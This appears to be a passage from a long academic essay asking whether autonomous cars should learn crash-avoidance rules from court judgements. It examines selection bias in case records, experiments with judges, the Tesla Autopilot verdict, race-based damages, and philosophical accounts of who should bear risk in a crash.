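An invented example shows what selection can do to a frequency. Suppose that drivers swerve 1,000 times to avoid somebody. The unreasonable swerves are more likely to reach judgement because they injure more people and make them angrier:

| | Reasonable swerves | Unreasonable swerves |
|---|---|---|
| All swerves | 900 | 100 |
| Share that reach judgement | 1% | 9% |
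| Judgements in the record | 9 | 9 |

Half the swerves in the record are unreasonable, although the true share is a tenth. A program that learned from these judgements would think swerving far more dangerous than it is, and would brake in many situations where a swerve was the better choice. In general,

odds in the record = true odds × ratio of the two shares

which here is (100 / 900) × (9% / 1%) = 1, or even odds.

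The researcher can correct for this by dividing each count by the share of such swerves that reached judgement. Nine divided by 1% gives back the 900 reasonable swerves, and nine divided by 9% gives back the 100 unreasonable ones. But the record does not contain those shares, so she would have to estimate them from crash reports or insurers' files, and small errors would change the result. If she thought that 5% of unreasonable swerves reached judgement instead of 9%, she would estimate that there were 180 of them, or 17% of all swerves instead of 10%. Eighteen judgements are also very few, so chance alone could easily produce five of one kind and thirteen of the other. It would be better to draw a random sample of swerves from crash reports and ask experts to assess each one, though the assessments would then come from experts and not from courts.

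Selection is less harmful when it depends only on facts that the researcher has recorded. For example, if swerves at night were nine times as likely to reach judgement as swerves by day, whether or not they were reasonable, the record would contain too many night-time cases, but the share of unreasonable swerves among them would be correct. A method that compares night-time cases only with each other, and daytime cases only with each other, would still work.

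If trials do cluster near the legal standard, a program that reasons from factors may benefit, because close cases show where the boundary lies better than easy ones do. But the selection of cases for trial can bias an average of awards. Suppose that half of all moderate injuries are worth $50,000 and half are worth $250,000, and that only the larger claims justify the cost of a trial. The true average is $150,000, but the average in the record is $250,000. If the averages for other severities were correct, the barrier in the swerve example would look two-thirds more harmful than it is. Settlement data could correct this if they included the small claims.

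### Cases that follow one another

Standard statistical methods assume that each observation is independent of the others, whereas judges are supposed to follow earlier decisions. If n judgements on a question are all correlated with one another to the same degree ρ, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 100 judgements have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, they provide about as much information as 2 independent judgements. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they provide only about as much as 9. A researcher can deal with this by grouping cases that follow the same leading decision and testing the program on whole groups it has not seen.

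When courts have followed a decision 100 times, the repetition adds little evidence that the original judge's view was a good one. A developer needs to know whether it was if she is using courts as a guide to reasonable conduct. A lawyer would object that the decision is settled law and should count for more than a new one, which is right if the aim is to predict what the next court will do.

Verdicts also affect which lawsuits come next. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), Marchant and Bazzi write that lawyers rush to bring a type of claim once it has won a large sum. After the first verdicts against Monsanto over its weedkiller Roundup, the number of suits rose from 5,000 to over 13,000 within months. If the same happened with autonomous cars, the record could fill with claims against one design even though that design had not become more dangerous.

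### Changes over time and between places

A developer who relies on old cases risks using decisions that a court might make differently today, because brakes, roads and expectations of drivers have all changed. Trends in results are also hard to interpret. Lahav and Siegelman consider several explanations besides a change in the law: the mix of cases may have changed, people may be filing weaker claims, or more aggressive defendants and more optimistic plaintiffs may be litigating weaker claims to the end.

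The usual statistical fix is to give older observations less weight and test the program on later ones. This is sensible for awards but wrong for a binding precedent, which does not weaken with age.

Differences between places can be just as large. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked several groups of judges to value the pain and suffering in one invented injury. The average award was $544,000 among New York judges, $375,000 among federal judges, $293,000 in Texas, $209,000 in Ohio and $118,000 in Canada. The New York judges sat in family courts and the Texas judges were newly elected, so location may not explain the whole spread. Even so, pooling awards from different places could distort comparisons between injuries. If most awards for paralysis came from New York and most awards for death came from Ohio, the pooled figures would make paralysis look about 2.6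 times worse relative to death than it should. Comparing injuries within each jurisdiction would fix this, but would leave a much smaller sample for each comparison.

Different liability rules are harder to adjust for. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh and Singh, 2025) reports that China's trial guidelines for road testing make the tester responsible for damage unless an overwhelming outside event or someone else's deliberate act caused it. India's Motor Vehicles Act assumes a human driver, who would probably have to prove that a fault in the car was to blame. The same crash could therefore count against the tester in China and the driver in India, even if the car behaved identically.

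### Too few dilemmas, and the wrong labels

A program cannot learn much about situations that hardly ever appear in its data, and fatal choices between one person and another hardly ever reach court. Suppose a developer found four independent judgements about drivers who had moved a danger onto an uninvolved person, and all four went against the driver. Even if courts were evenly divided on the question, four such judgements would all go against the driver one time in sixteen. The developer could add thousands of ordinary negligence cases and still learn little about the dilemma.

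One way to get a better sample is to give judges invented cases, as Rachlinski and Wistrich did. Researchers could then collect as many dilemmas as they liked and choose them at random. But the answers would bind nobody, and the judges would not have heard evidence or argument, which are two of the main reasons for trusting courts.

A larger sample would not solve the problem with the labels. A court assesses what the driver did, and seldom has to rank everything she could have done. Suppose 100 drivers face the choice in the swerve example, all of them brake, and courts find none negligent. The record would contain 100 judgements in favour of braking and no information about the barrier, even if steering into it would have been less harmful every time. Engineers could reconstruct each crash and simulate the other options, but the estimates of harm would come from the engineers, and the judgements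 would only show which actions the law allows.

The label also depends on the victim's behaviour. In Minnesota and Ohio, injured people recover nothing if they were more at fault than the defendant. A driver who was 49% to blame therefore wins the case, and a database that stores only the result records that driver the same way as a blameless one. Recording the percentages would fix this where a judge or jury has stated them.

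### From human drivers to machines

Even a perfect record of human driving cases would describe people, who make different mistakes from machines. Many human crashes involve drinking, speeding or phone use. A machine is more likely to misread its sensors or meet a situation that its designers did not expect. A researcher can give cases like these more weight if the record contains some, but weighting cannot help if it contains none.

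A court might also treat a machine differently from a human driver on the same facts. Judges make allowances for drivers who panic in a sudden emergency, but they may not do the same for software that a manufacturer has had time to test. A developer should therefore set aside cases that drivers won because they had no time to think. It is safer to keep cases in which the judge thought the manoeuvre was sensible for anyone in that position. Somebody has to read the reasons for each decision to sort the cases, and juries usually don't give any.

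Precedents about humans are sometimes too lenient for machines, which can have abilities that humans lack. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across an unlit road in Tempe, Arizona. Marchant and Bazzi think a human driver would probably have hit her too. But the car's lidar, a laser sensor that works in the dark, reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, which was enough time to stop. Uber had disabled the automatic braking, and the operator was watching a television show on her phone. A decision excusing a driver who could not see in the dark would be a poor guide to what that car should have done.

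Marchant and Bazzi expect one familiar rule to apply to autonomous cars too. They think a court may excuse a crash if the car caused it to avoid a more harmful one that would not have been its fault. This is a prediction about how the law will develop, and they cite no decision involving a machine to support it.

Studies of the public suggest that people may not judge human and automated drivers alike. Rachlinski and Wistrich review an experiment in which participants thought it morally appropriate to swerve and kill one person instead of five, whether a human or an automated car made the choice. But related work by the experimenters found that people held the machine more responsible for choosing. In another study, participants were more likely to call the swerve moral when a human had made it.

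### Experiments with 967 judges

Rachlinski and Wistrich's experiments are the most direct evidence on whether judges treat machines differently. They recruited 967 judges, nearly all trial judges, at judicial education conferences in the United States and Canada, and estimate that over 90% of those present took part. Each judge read a short account of a taxi that hit a pedestrian after a flash of light from a mirrored building. In one version the light fooled a human driver, and in the other it fooled the sensors of a fully self-driving car. Both versions stated that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates.

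In the experiment on fault, which involved 531 judges, the pedestrian was jaywalking and looking at her phone. The judges divided the blame between her and the taxi company, putting an average of 52% on the company when the car drove itself and 43% when a human drove. She would be entitled to some money if the company bore at least half the blame, and 67% of judges assigned it that much when the car drove itself, compared with 51% when a human drove. Both differences were statistically significant.

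The experiment also showed that decisions about human drivers have biases of their own. Some judges read about a driver called Brad, Bonnie or DeShawn, and on average they put 39% of the blame on Brad, 43% on DeShawn and 47% on Bonnie. The differences between these averages were not significant, but significantly more judges put at least half the blame on Bonnie than on Brad. Bonnie's results did not differ significantly from the self-driving car's.

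The other 436 judges took part in an experiment on damages. Here the pedestrian was on a crossing, the taxi company accepted full liability, and the only question was how much to award for pain and suffering:

| | Self-driving taxi | Human-driven taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Average award | $330,000 | $256,000 |
| Median award | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Judges who awarded nothing | 6% | 13% |
| Judges who awarded $1 million or more | 13% | 9% |

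The average award was 29% higher for the self-driving taxi, but a few very large awards heavily affected that figure, and the medians were the same. The share of zero awards differed significantly, but the share of awards of $1 million or more did not. A regression designed for such uneven data found a significant overall effect. Republican judges accounted for most of it, awarding an average of $365,000 for the self-driving taxi and $172,000 otherwise, while Democrats averaged $430,000 and $409,000.

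The researchers interpret both results as bias. That interpretation is more convincing for damages than for fault, because in the damages cases the injury was identical and the company had already accepted liability. When deciding fault, a judge could reasonably expect more care from a machine that never gets distracted, or think a team of engineers had less excuse than a driver with a second to react. The judges may also have imagined that the machine did not brake and so hit the pedestrian harder, although the description of the injury was the same.

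The design has other limits. More than a fifth of the judges in the damages experiment gave no figure, and many complained that they had too little information. The judges heard no lawyers or witnesses and did not have to write an opinion. Both experiments used an accident that nobody could have anticipated. Rachlinski and Wistrich mention another study in which the driver had a chance to anticipate the danger and people blamed the human more than the machine. They also think the effect could fade as self-driving cars become familiar.

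### What juries may do

In the United States, juries decide many of these cases, and Marchant and Bazzi predict that they will be harsh on autonomous cars. Jurors tend to overreact to risks that are new, uncertain and outside their control. After an accident, they also overestimate how foreseeable it was, even when the judge has told them not to. People react especially badly when a product meant to protect them causes the harm. In one study, participants were willing to double their risk of death to avoid a small chance that a safety device would kill them.

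Jurors may be more forgiving of the manufacturer if they learn that the cars reduce deaths overall. They also tend to look at the number of accidents and ignore how much activity produced them. In one experiment, potential jurors thought two chemical companies equally reckless when each had had two accidents, even though one had made five times as many trips. This tendency might help a manufacturer with few crashes but hurt one with a huge and very safe fleet.

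The most important finding for a minimal-harm rule is that mock jurors were more likely to punish a company that had carried out a cost-benefit analysis than one that had not. They also imposed higher punitive damages when the company had correctly placed a higher value on life. In a real case in 1999, a California jury awarded $4.9 billion against General Motors after a crash in which a fuel tank caught fire. The jury had seen a 1973 memo in which an engineer weighed the cost of a safer tank against the value of the lives it would save. A car that used Goodall's formula would need a table of severities, which a lawyer for an injured person would want to show the jury.

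If jurors punish manufacturers for calculating, their verdicts will make careful calculation look like misconduct. A program trained on those verdicts could learn to avoid comparing harms. This is still a prediction, since Marchant and Bazzi rely on evidence from other products and from mock juries, not on a set of verdicts about driverless cars.

### What the first cases decided

The most important verdict so far concerns a driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and brakes but needs constant supervision. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he bent down to look for his phone and went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

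In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report. The jury decided that Tesla's design and introduction of Autopilot had helped to make drivers inattentive. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* divides the damages of about $243 million into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two awards are compensation, and their total of $42.6 million is only Tesla's 33% share of losses that the jury valued at about $129 million. A researcher who recorded the whole $243 million as the harm done would overstate it by almost 90%, and one who recorded only Tesla's share of the compensation would count about a third of it.

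Tesla asked the court to discard the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that the verdict violated Florida law and due process, and that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury (Electrek, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. It maintains that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

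In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would reduce them to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes a brief from the same month in which business groups oppose any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal is pending, so the court could still change or overturn the verdict.

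*Benavides* is itself a product of selection. McGee settled with the plaintiffs before the trial, but Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer. Fortune (2025) reports that many similar cases against the company had been dismissed or settled. Treating this verdict as typical of Autopilot crashes would therefore mean generalising from a rare case that both sides were willing to take to trial.

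Two early claims over self-driving test cars were settled on undisclosed terms, so a database of judgements would include neither. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's relatives. General Motors settled in 2018 with Oscar Nilsson, whose motorcycle had hit one of its test cars in San Francisco in December 2017 after the car started to change lanes and then moved back. The company settled even though the police report blamed Nilsson alone.

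None of these cases concerned a machine that had compared two possible victims and selected one. The Benavides claim, for example, was about Autopilot letting the driver stop watching the road. No court appears to have judged a machine's choice between victims yet. When such a case does arise, the car's records may show the value its software assigned to each person, and the manufacturer will have a strong reason to settle before a jury sees them.

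## Do court judgements track what is morally right?

Suppose a researcher corrected every distortion in the case record and knew exactly what courts would decide about any crash. She would still need a reason to think that a machine ought to behave as those decisions suggest. That reason depends on three premises:

- Courts aim to decide what people ought, morally, to have done.
- Their decisions usually come close to it.
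- A standard for judging one past act also suits a policy that will govern thousands of future ones.

A manufacturer that only wants to stay within the law needs none of the three. Santoni de Sio needs only the third, because he values legal rules as workable compromises and does not claim that judges have special moral insight. Anyone who proposes using precedent in place of ethical judgement needs all three.

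### What a finding of liability means

A court's decision about payment or punishment need not match the moral answer. In *Vincent*, the shipowner had to pay for damage to the dock even though the crew had acted prudently. Conversely, people who act badly may owe nothing. If two drivers run a red light while looking at their phones and only one kills a pedestrian, only that driver will owe damages, although both drove equally badly. The burden of proof can also make a verdict differ from the moral answer. A jury that thinks a driver is 80% likely to be guilty of a crime should acquit, and a database would record the acquittal as a judgement in the driver's favour.

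In a negligence case, the court decides whether a driver was careless by considering what a reasonable person would have done, which is close to asking what the driver ought to have done. A developer who reads the court's reasons can use that part of the judgement and ignore the rules about payment and proof. A program that learns from outcomes can't separate the court's view of the conduct from everything else that affected the result.

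### Measuring how judges reason

If judges aim at what is right, their written reasons might show it. In *Automated Classification of Modes of Moral Reasoning in Judicial Decisions*, Mainali, Meier and colleagues tried to measure how often American appeal judges reason from consequences and how often from duties. They collected 14 consequentialist and 11 deontological philosophy papers and cut each group into 100 chunks. They trained a classifier that weights each word or short phrase and uses those weights to sort passages. It classified over 90% of the test passages correctly.

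The team applied it to federal appeal court opinions from 1883 to 2013 and found that consequentialist reasoning rose sharply in the 1930s. They suggest that the Depression may have made judges focus more on results, or that judges may have absorbed legal realism, a movement that regarded law as a means to an end. They also mention a more mundane possibility, that judges began to decide more cases under statutes and so used words like "code" and "rule" more often.

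The sample paragraphs strongly suggest that the classifier was responding to individual words rather than moral reasoning. It confidently labelled a passage about customs duties, which are taxes on imports, as deontological, and gave the same label to one about an insurer's duty to defend its customer in court. The passages it labelled consequentialist include one about the meaning of "code" in a patent and another about a company's job codes. None of these passages contains moral reasoning, and the team had added an "other" category for such text. The 90% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because chunks of the same paper could appear in both the training and the test data.

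So the study provides almost no evidence about what judges aim at. Even a perfect classifier would show only which kinds of argument judges write down, not whether those arguments are correct. Individual judgements are more informative. Lord Coleridge discussed the value of lives at length in *Dudley and Stephens*, and the German court based its aircraft ruling on human dignity. But in most road cases the judge applies settled law to disputed facts and does not need to discuss morality.

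### Wrongs that the law permits

English law and the law of most American states impose no general duty to rescue a stranger. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a man urged a visitor to jump into a deep trench of water and then did nothing while the visitor drowned. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that the man had no duty to rescue him, though most people would think he behaved appallingly.

Machines, too, will sometimes be able to help people in danger. A delivery robot may pass a man lying face down in a puddle, and a car may be able to stop behind a fallen cyclist and shield him from traffic with no more damage than a dented bumper. A program that learned only from findings of liability would have little basis for helping in either case.

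A defender of precedent can fairly argue that the Pennsylvania court did not approve of watching a man drown when it declined to hold the onlooker liable. Judges may have good reasons for not enforcing a duty that is hard to define. But if so, a developer cannot treat "not liable" as approval. They would need a separate label for conduct that the law allows without endorsing, and another source of rules for it. Which conduct gets that label would also depend on the country, since Germany makes it a crime to withhold reasonable help in an accident.

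### Unequal damages

Courts set awards to compensate people, so on a scale of harm built from those awards, a death can rank below a paralysis, and the same injury ranks differently in different people.

In *G.M.M. v. Kimpson*, the federal judge Jack Weinstein (2015) had to deal with one source of the difference. A small boy in Brooklyn had absorbed lead dust in the flat his parents rented, and the jury had to estimate what he would have earned if he had been healthy, which depended on how long he would have stayed in education. His father had a bachelor's degree and his mother a master's, but the landlord's lawyer questioned an expert using figures showing that only about 7% of Hispanics gained a master's degree. The landlord's own economist estimated the boy's losses at $2.51 million if he would otherwise have completed a bachelor's degree, and $1.38 million if he would have stopped after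 high school. Treating him as an average Hispanic male could therefore have cut the estimate by almost half.

Weinstein ruled that the Constitution did not allow it, and told the jury to consider the boy's own family instead. The jury awarded $2,005,000 in total. But a federal trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and the practice was common. In *California Bars the Calculation of Tort Damages Based on Race, Gender and Ethnicity*, Engstrom and Rabin (2019) cite a 2009 survey of forensic economists, who prepare these estimates, in which 44% said they would account for race and 92% for gender when projecting an injured child's wages. They also cite a newspaper analysis that found a 20-year-old Black woman would recover $1.24 million in lost wages, while a white man of the same age with the same education and injury would recover $2.28 million.

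A car doesn't need to know anybody's race for this to affect its choices. Suppose that two injuries are equally disabling, but four-fifths of the people who suffer one are white men and four-fifths of those who suffer the other are Black women. If everyone else with each injury belongs to the other group, the average awards for lost wages are

0.8 × 2.28 + 0.2 × 1.24 = 2.07 million

0.2 × 2.28 + 0.8 × 1.24 = 1.45 million

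The scale would rate one injury 43% worse than the other for no medical reason. A researcher can remove the effect by assuming the same earnings for everyone, but only if she knows what earnings the court assumed in each case.

Defenders of these tables argue that unequal wages are a symptom of wider social problems, and that a court should estimate lost earnings as accurately as it can. This argument has some force if the court's only task is to replace what the person would have earned. Critics reply that the tables project past discrimination into the future and do not account for any progress during the victim's lifetime. A developer does not need to settle this dispute, because even a perfect forecast of a person's wages would not measure how bad the injury is.

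Since January 2020, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 41* (2019) has forbidden reducing damages for lost earnings on the basis of race, ethnicity or gender. It does not cover damages for future care, which can also fall if a court assumes a shorter life. A bill introduced in the US Senate in June 2025 would apply a similar ban in federal courts, according to congress.wiki (2025). Neither measure would change past awards or address class. Under Weinstein's approach, a child whose parents had left school early would probably still receive less for the same poisoning.

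### Old cases and rejected values

Weinstein's opinion also describes *The Saginaw* (1905), in which a federal court in New York assessed damages for eight people killed when two steamships collided. The court used census figures on the shorter average lives of Black Americans to reduce the awards for the six Black victims. On average it cut those awards by 10% more than the awards for the white victims, and it cut three of them by at least 40%. The US Supreme Court had recently approved racial segregation in *Plessy v. Ferguson* and did not reject it until *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954.

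Courts correct their mistakes, and that is the strongest argument for trusting their decisions over time. Appeal judges overrule bad decisions, legislators change bad rules, and Weinstein relied on his own earlier ruling in *McMillan v. City of New York* (2008), where he refused to use race-based life expectancy against a man injured in a ferry crash. But that ruling came 103 years after *The Saginaw*. The correction would also be hard for a program to detect. Trial decisions don't bind other courts, so later courts can stop following one without overruling it. Software that discarded only overruled cases might keep *The Saginaw* indefinitely.

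Judges who correct an old decision also need a standard for judging it wrong. Weinstein had the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and evidence that differences in life expectancy are due much more to income and living conditions than to race. A program that had only the old awards would lack both the guarantee and the evidence.

### Does public agreement confirm the courts?

A developer could check precedents against public opinion, but an experiment in Huang's *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* (2019) suggests that the two aren't fully independent. If judges and ordinary people both think that a car should not hit an uninvolved cyclist, their agreement may therefore be weaker evidence that they are right than it seems.

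Huang analysed answers from 952 American adults, leaving out anyone who had attended law school or studied artificial intelligence. They all read about a driverless car, controlled by an AI called Charlie, that swerves away from a falling tree and is now heading for two cyclists. It can carry on and seriously injure both, or turn into a ditch and seriously injure its passenger, who owns it. At random, participants learned that the law required the car to protect its passengers, that the law required it to minimise casualties without favouring them, or that there was no law on the matter. Everyone then learned that Charlie had chosen the ditch, and judged that choice:

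| What participants were told about the law | Morally prohibited | Morally permissible | Morally required | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect passengers | 16.4% | 53.1% | 30.6% | 311 |
| Minimise casualties | 9.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% | 331 |
| No law | 8.1% | 57.1% | 34.8% | 310 |

Compared with the law protecting passengers, the law requiring cars to minimise casualties raised the share of people who thought the sacrifice morally required (by 14 percentage points) and lowered the share who thought it prohibited (by 7 points). Both differences were statistically significant. The group with no law is a less reliable baseline, because people may take the absence of a rule to mean any choice is acceptable.

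The law affected participants' opinions, but most thought the sacrifice at least permissible either way, with about 84% saying so when they believed it was illegal and 91% when the law required it. Huang tested only one story with an imaginary law. Participants also answered a question about that law just before they judged the choice, which may have hinted at the answer he wanted. Still, he had reported a similar effect in 2016 for a human who could divert a runaway train.

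An invented calculation shows why this weakens the support that public opinion can give to a precedent. Suppose a developer thinks a precedent has an even chance of being morally right. If most people would agree with a right precedent 80% of the time and with a wrong one 40% of the time, their agreement raises the chance that it is right to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 67%

Now suppose that people partly take their views from the law, so that most of them would agree with a right precedent 90% of the time and with a wrong one 80% of the time. Their agreement raises the chance only to

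0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

This assumes a much stronger influence than Huang found, so real agreement would be stronger evidence than this implies, but weaker than the number of people agreeing would suggest. Huang also points out that the influence could reinforce itself if a law makes people approve of a choice and their approval then encourages similar laws. The Moral Machine data may also partly reflect the law's influence, because visitors who preferred to spare people crossing legally already knew which people were following the law.

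### One crash and a whole fleet

A court looks back at one crash with the people involved in front of it, while a developer writes a rule for every car the company sells. Some of the developer's most important choices never look like choices in any single case. Huang gives the example of a car that can drive slightly closer to a motorcyclist on its left to leave more room for a lorry on its right.

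Suppose a manufacturer makes this adjustment across its fleet, and each year it saves 20 passengers and kills 10 more motorcyclists. If the motorcyclists' families sued, they would find that the car had kept to its lane and obeyed the speed limit, and a judge might reasonably find no negligence in any of the ten cases. No judgement would mention that the company had shifted risk from its customers onto other people, and nobody would have asked whether that was acceptable. The harm avoided is twice the harm imposed, so the policy passes the earlier test if k, the extra weight on harm to uninvolved people, is below two.

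Courts can examine policies in some cases. In a claim over a defective design, the court compares one way of building the car with another, and the German Constitutional Court reviewed the whole law on hijacked aircraft before any plane had been shot down under it. But a design claim starts with an injured person, and the 20 passengers who survived would never know that they had an interest in the case. A regulator with crash data for the whole fleet would be much more likely to notice the pattern.

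The public may already assign some responsibility to parties outside the crash itself. Among Huang's participants who thought the sacrifice morally wrong, 66% said the company behind the AI bore some responsibility, 43% said lawmakers did, and only 11% said the AI did.

### The case against minimising harm

Minimising harm looks most attractive when it is a policy for everyone. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that nobody knows what position they will be in when a crash happens. If N people each have the same chance of being in any position, and h_i is the harm to the person in position i, then each person's expected harm is

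Σ (1/N) · h_i = (Σ h_i) / N

The rule with the smallest total harm therefore gives everybody the smallest expected harm, and even a selfish person should choose it.

But similar reasoning also supports killing healthy people for their organs. In 1975 the philosopher John Harris described a "survival lottery" for a society with perfect organ transplants. Whenever two patients need different organs, a computer selects a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person to save both patients. Fewer people die, and everyone's chance of a long life improves. Most people still think the lottery would be wrong, which suggests that people have rights or claims that a lower death toll can't override.

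Philippa Foot, who invented the trolley problem, explained the difference by distinguishing two kinds of duty. People have a strong duty not to injure others and a weaker one to help them, so a doctor may not kill one patient to save five. This distinction may not protect the cyclist in the swerve example, although it seems to. Foot's trolley had a driver, and she thought he should injure as few people as possible because he would injure somebody whichever track he took. A moving car is in much the same position, because if it stays in its lane it injures the pedestrian rather than merely failing to help her.

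Judith Jarvis Thomson looked instead at what each person could claim from the others. In one of her examples, five workmen on the main track know the danger and earn extra pay for it. The man on the side track is having a picnic there because the mayor invited him and promised it was safe. The mayor, who controls the trolley, should not turn it towards him. On this view, somebody sitting in a roadside café has a very strong claim not to be hit. The cyclist's claim is weaker because he chose to ride in traffic, but he has done nothing to give it up.

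So "uninvolved" can mean that a person would have been safe if the car had not turned, or that the person never accepted the risks of traffic. The cyclist is uninvolved in the first sense but arguably not in the second. A developer who wanted to protect uninvolved people would have to choose one of these meanings, and could still minimise harm among everyone else.

These objections are a bigger problem for a minimal-harm rule than for precedent. The court in *Dudley and Stephens* did not accept that saving three men justified killing the boy, and D'Amato and colleagues' duty of care protects the cyclist regardless of the total harm. Courts may be closer to ordinary morality here than Goodall's formula is. A harm scale based on court awards lacks this advantage, because it puts the courts' figures into a formula that ignores the courts' limits on harming people.

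### Who created the danger?

Kauppinen argues in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that risk should fall on the people responsible for it. He accepts as the default a version of harm minimisation that ignores harms that are trivial compared with the others, so a driver should not break a cyclist's arm to save a thousand parked cars. But he thinks responsibility takes priority over this default when somebody has created the danger.

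In Kauppinen's main example, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can hit them or steer onto the footpath, where a man is walking back from lunch. Kauppinen thinks she must not steer towards the man, even though she would hit one person instead of three. In a second version, the three are marathon runners whom a misleading sign has sent the wrong way. They also caused the danger, but they could not have known it, so they keep their full right not to be hit and the driver should save the larger group.

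The students lose that right because they meet three conditions: they should have known that they might create a dangerous situation, they could have acted differently without unreasonable sacrifice, and they acted voluntarily. Kauppinen argues that if someone has to be harmed because of the students' choice, fairness requires that it be them and not a stranger. He doesn't think they deserve to be hurt.

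Kauppinen concludes that a self-driving car should by default put more of the risk on its user. For example, a well-maintained car might go out of control through no fault of its owner, and have to either hit a woman sunbathing in a park or take him into a ravine. The owner knowingly accepted a small risk of endangering others by choosing to travel by car, and the woman did not. Because the owner's responsibility is slight, Kauppinen suggests that the car might choose at random, with perhaps a four-fifths chance of the ravine, though he gives no basis for that fraction.

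A human driver in the same position might be entitled to save herself, because morality may not demand that people give up their own lives. The programmer can't use that excuse, since the programmer's life isn't at stake. A court could therefore rightly forgive a driver for a choice that no manufacturer should program, which is a strong reason to doubt that a standard for judging drivers suits the people who write rules for machines.

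In the swerve example, Kauppinen's view would protect the cyclist. It would count in favour of braking and leaving the risk with the pedestrian if she stepped out recklessly, and in favour of the barrier if she was as blameless as the runners. He does not explain how much carelessness outweighs a given injury, so it is unclear whether a moment's inattention would justify a 60% chance of paralysis. Santoni de Sio, by contrast, would protect even careless pedestrians.

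Courts already reduce damages when a victim was partly to blame, but they have months to hear evidence, while a car must respond within a second. Kauppinen doubts that vehicles will soon be able to judge people's states of mind. Better software might now recognise a runner's race number, but it could not detect the misleading sign several streets away that made the runners innocent. Kauppinen suggests accepting some unjust injuries if the cars save enough lives, or having human drivers take over where there are many pedestrians. But a human driver can't take over in the last second, and a fully driverless taxi has no driver.

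### Wright's argument for justice over ethics

In *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, Wright rejects the assumption behind all the objections so far, that a gap between law and morality is a problem. Wright argues that machines should follow only what Immanuel Kant called duties of right, which the state may enforce, and not duties of virtue, which it may not. For Kant, an action is right if it leaves everyone else as free as the person acting, under laws that apply to all. A person fulfils a duty of right whether they obey out of goodness or fear.

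There are good practical reasons for this. A machine may be unable to act from moral motives, but it can still do what a duty outwardly requires. Those requirements are also fairly precise, which makes them easier to program. The most important reason is political, because a machine that acted on somebody's ethical views would impose them on people who had never accepted them. Even if a man on a footbridge ought to jump in front of a trolley to save five people, no other person or machine may push him.

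Wright also has an unusual account of dilemmas. If a car has a strict legal duty not to kill one person and the same duty not to kill five others, its duties contradict each other. A simpler example is a town that requires drivers to stop at every stop sign, forbids them to stop outside a military base, and then puts a stop sign outside the base. The state can't justly enforce either of two contradictory duties, so the legislature or the courts must revise the law until it is consistent. Wright cares less about which answer they choose than about whether the process is fair, and different places may choose different answers.

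This is the best available answer to the complaint that law is not the same as morality. But it doesn't show that courts are the right source, because a statute would do just as well. The argument also excludes some judgements, because Wright requires law to respect everyone's equal freedom. *The Saginaw* plainly failed that test, so somebody has to decide which precedents are just enough to use. Wright also accepts that the law leaves the choice open where no public authority has settled the conflict. Courts have hardly ever ruled on choices between victims, so the law would leave open most of the cases in which a developer needs help.

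The earlier difficulty about liability arises in Wright's own road example. Five people are illegally crossing a highway, and a car can avoid them only by killing a motorcyclist in the next lane. Wright accepts Casey's prediction that the manufacturer will let each state's liability rule decide whether the car swerves, and regards each state's rule as legitimate. But a rule that makes the company pay for every death settles only who pays, and the legislature may never have considered whether a car should kill a motorcyclist because one death costs the company less than five.

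### Law as a minimum

A more modest position is that the law sets a minimum which ethics may exceed. Wright allows for this in people, noting that someone with a legal right to kill an attacker might still have an ethical duty not to. For a machine, the developer would use legal doctrine to rule out some options and then choose among the rest on moral grounds:

choose X from L to minimise Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

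L is the set of lawful options, and the severities s(x) come from a scale that the developer can defend without relying on court awards. This approach handles failures to rescue well, because the law rarely forbids a car to stop and help. It also removes the need to use unequal awards, and courts only have to be good at identifying clearly unacceptable conduct.

The more strictly a developer reads the law, the less room it leaves for ethics. Under D'Amato and colleagues' version of the duty of care, braking is the only lawful option in the swerve example, so the developer has no choice to make. The German rules also permit swerving into the barrier, which would then be the choice under most scales. If a precedent requires something wrong, the manufacturer can only obey it, challenge it in court or ask legislators to change it.

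Doing more than the minimum also places a burden on someone. A person who runs into the road to rescue a stranger risks her own life, but a manufacturer that programs its cars to be heroic risks its passengers' lives. Manufacturers could avoid imposing this risk by letting passengers decide. Kauppinen could accept a setting that lets passengers take on more of the danger, but not one that protects them by shifting it onto people outside the car.
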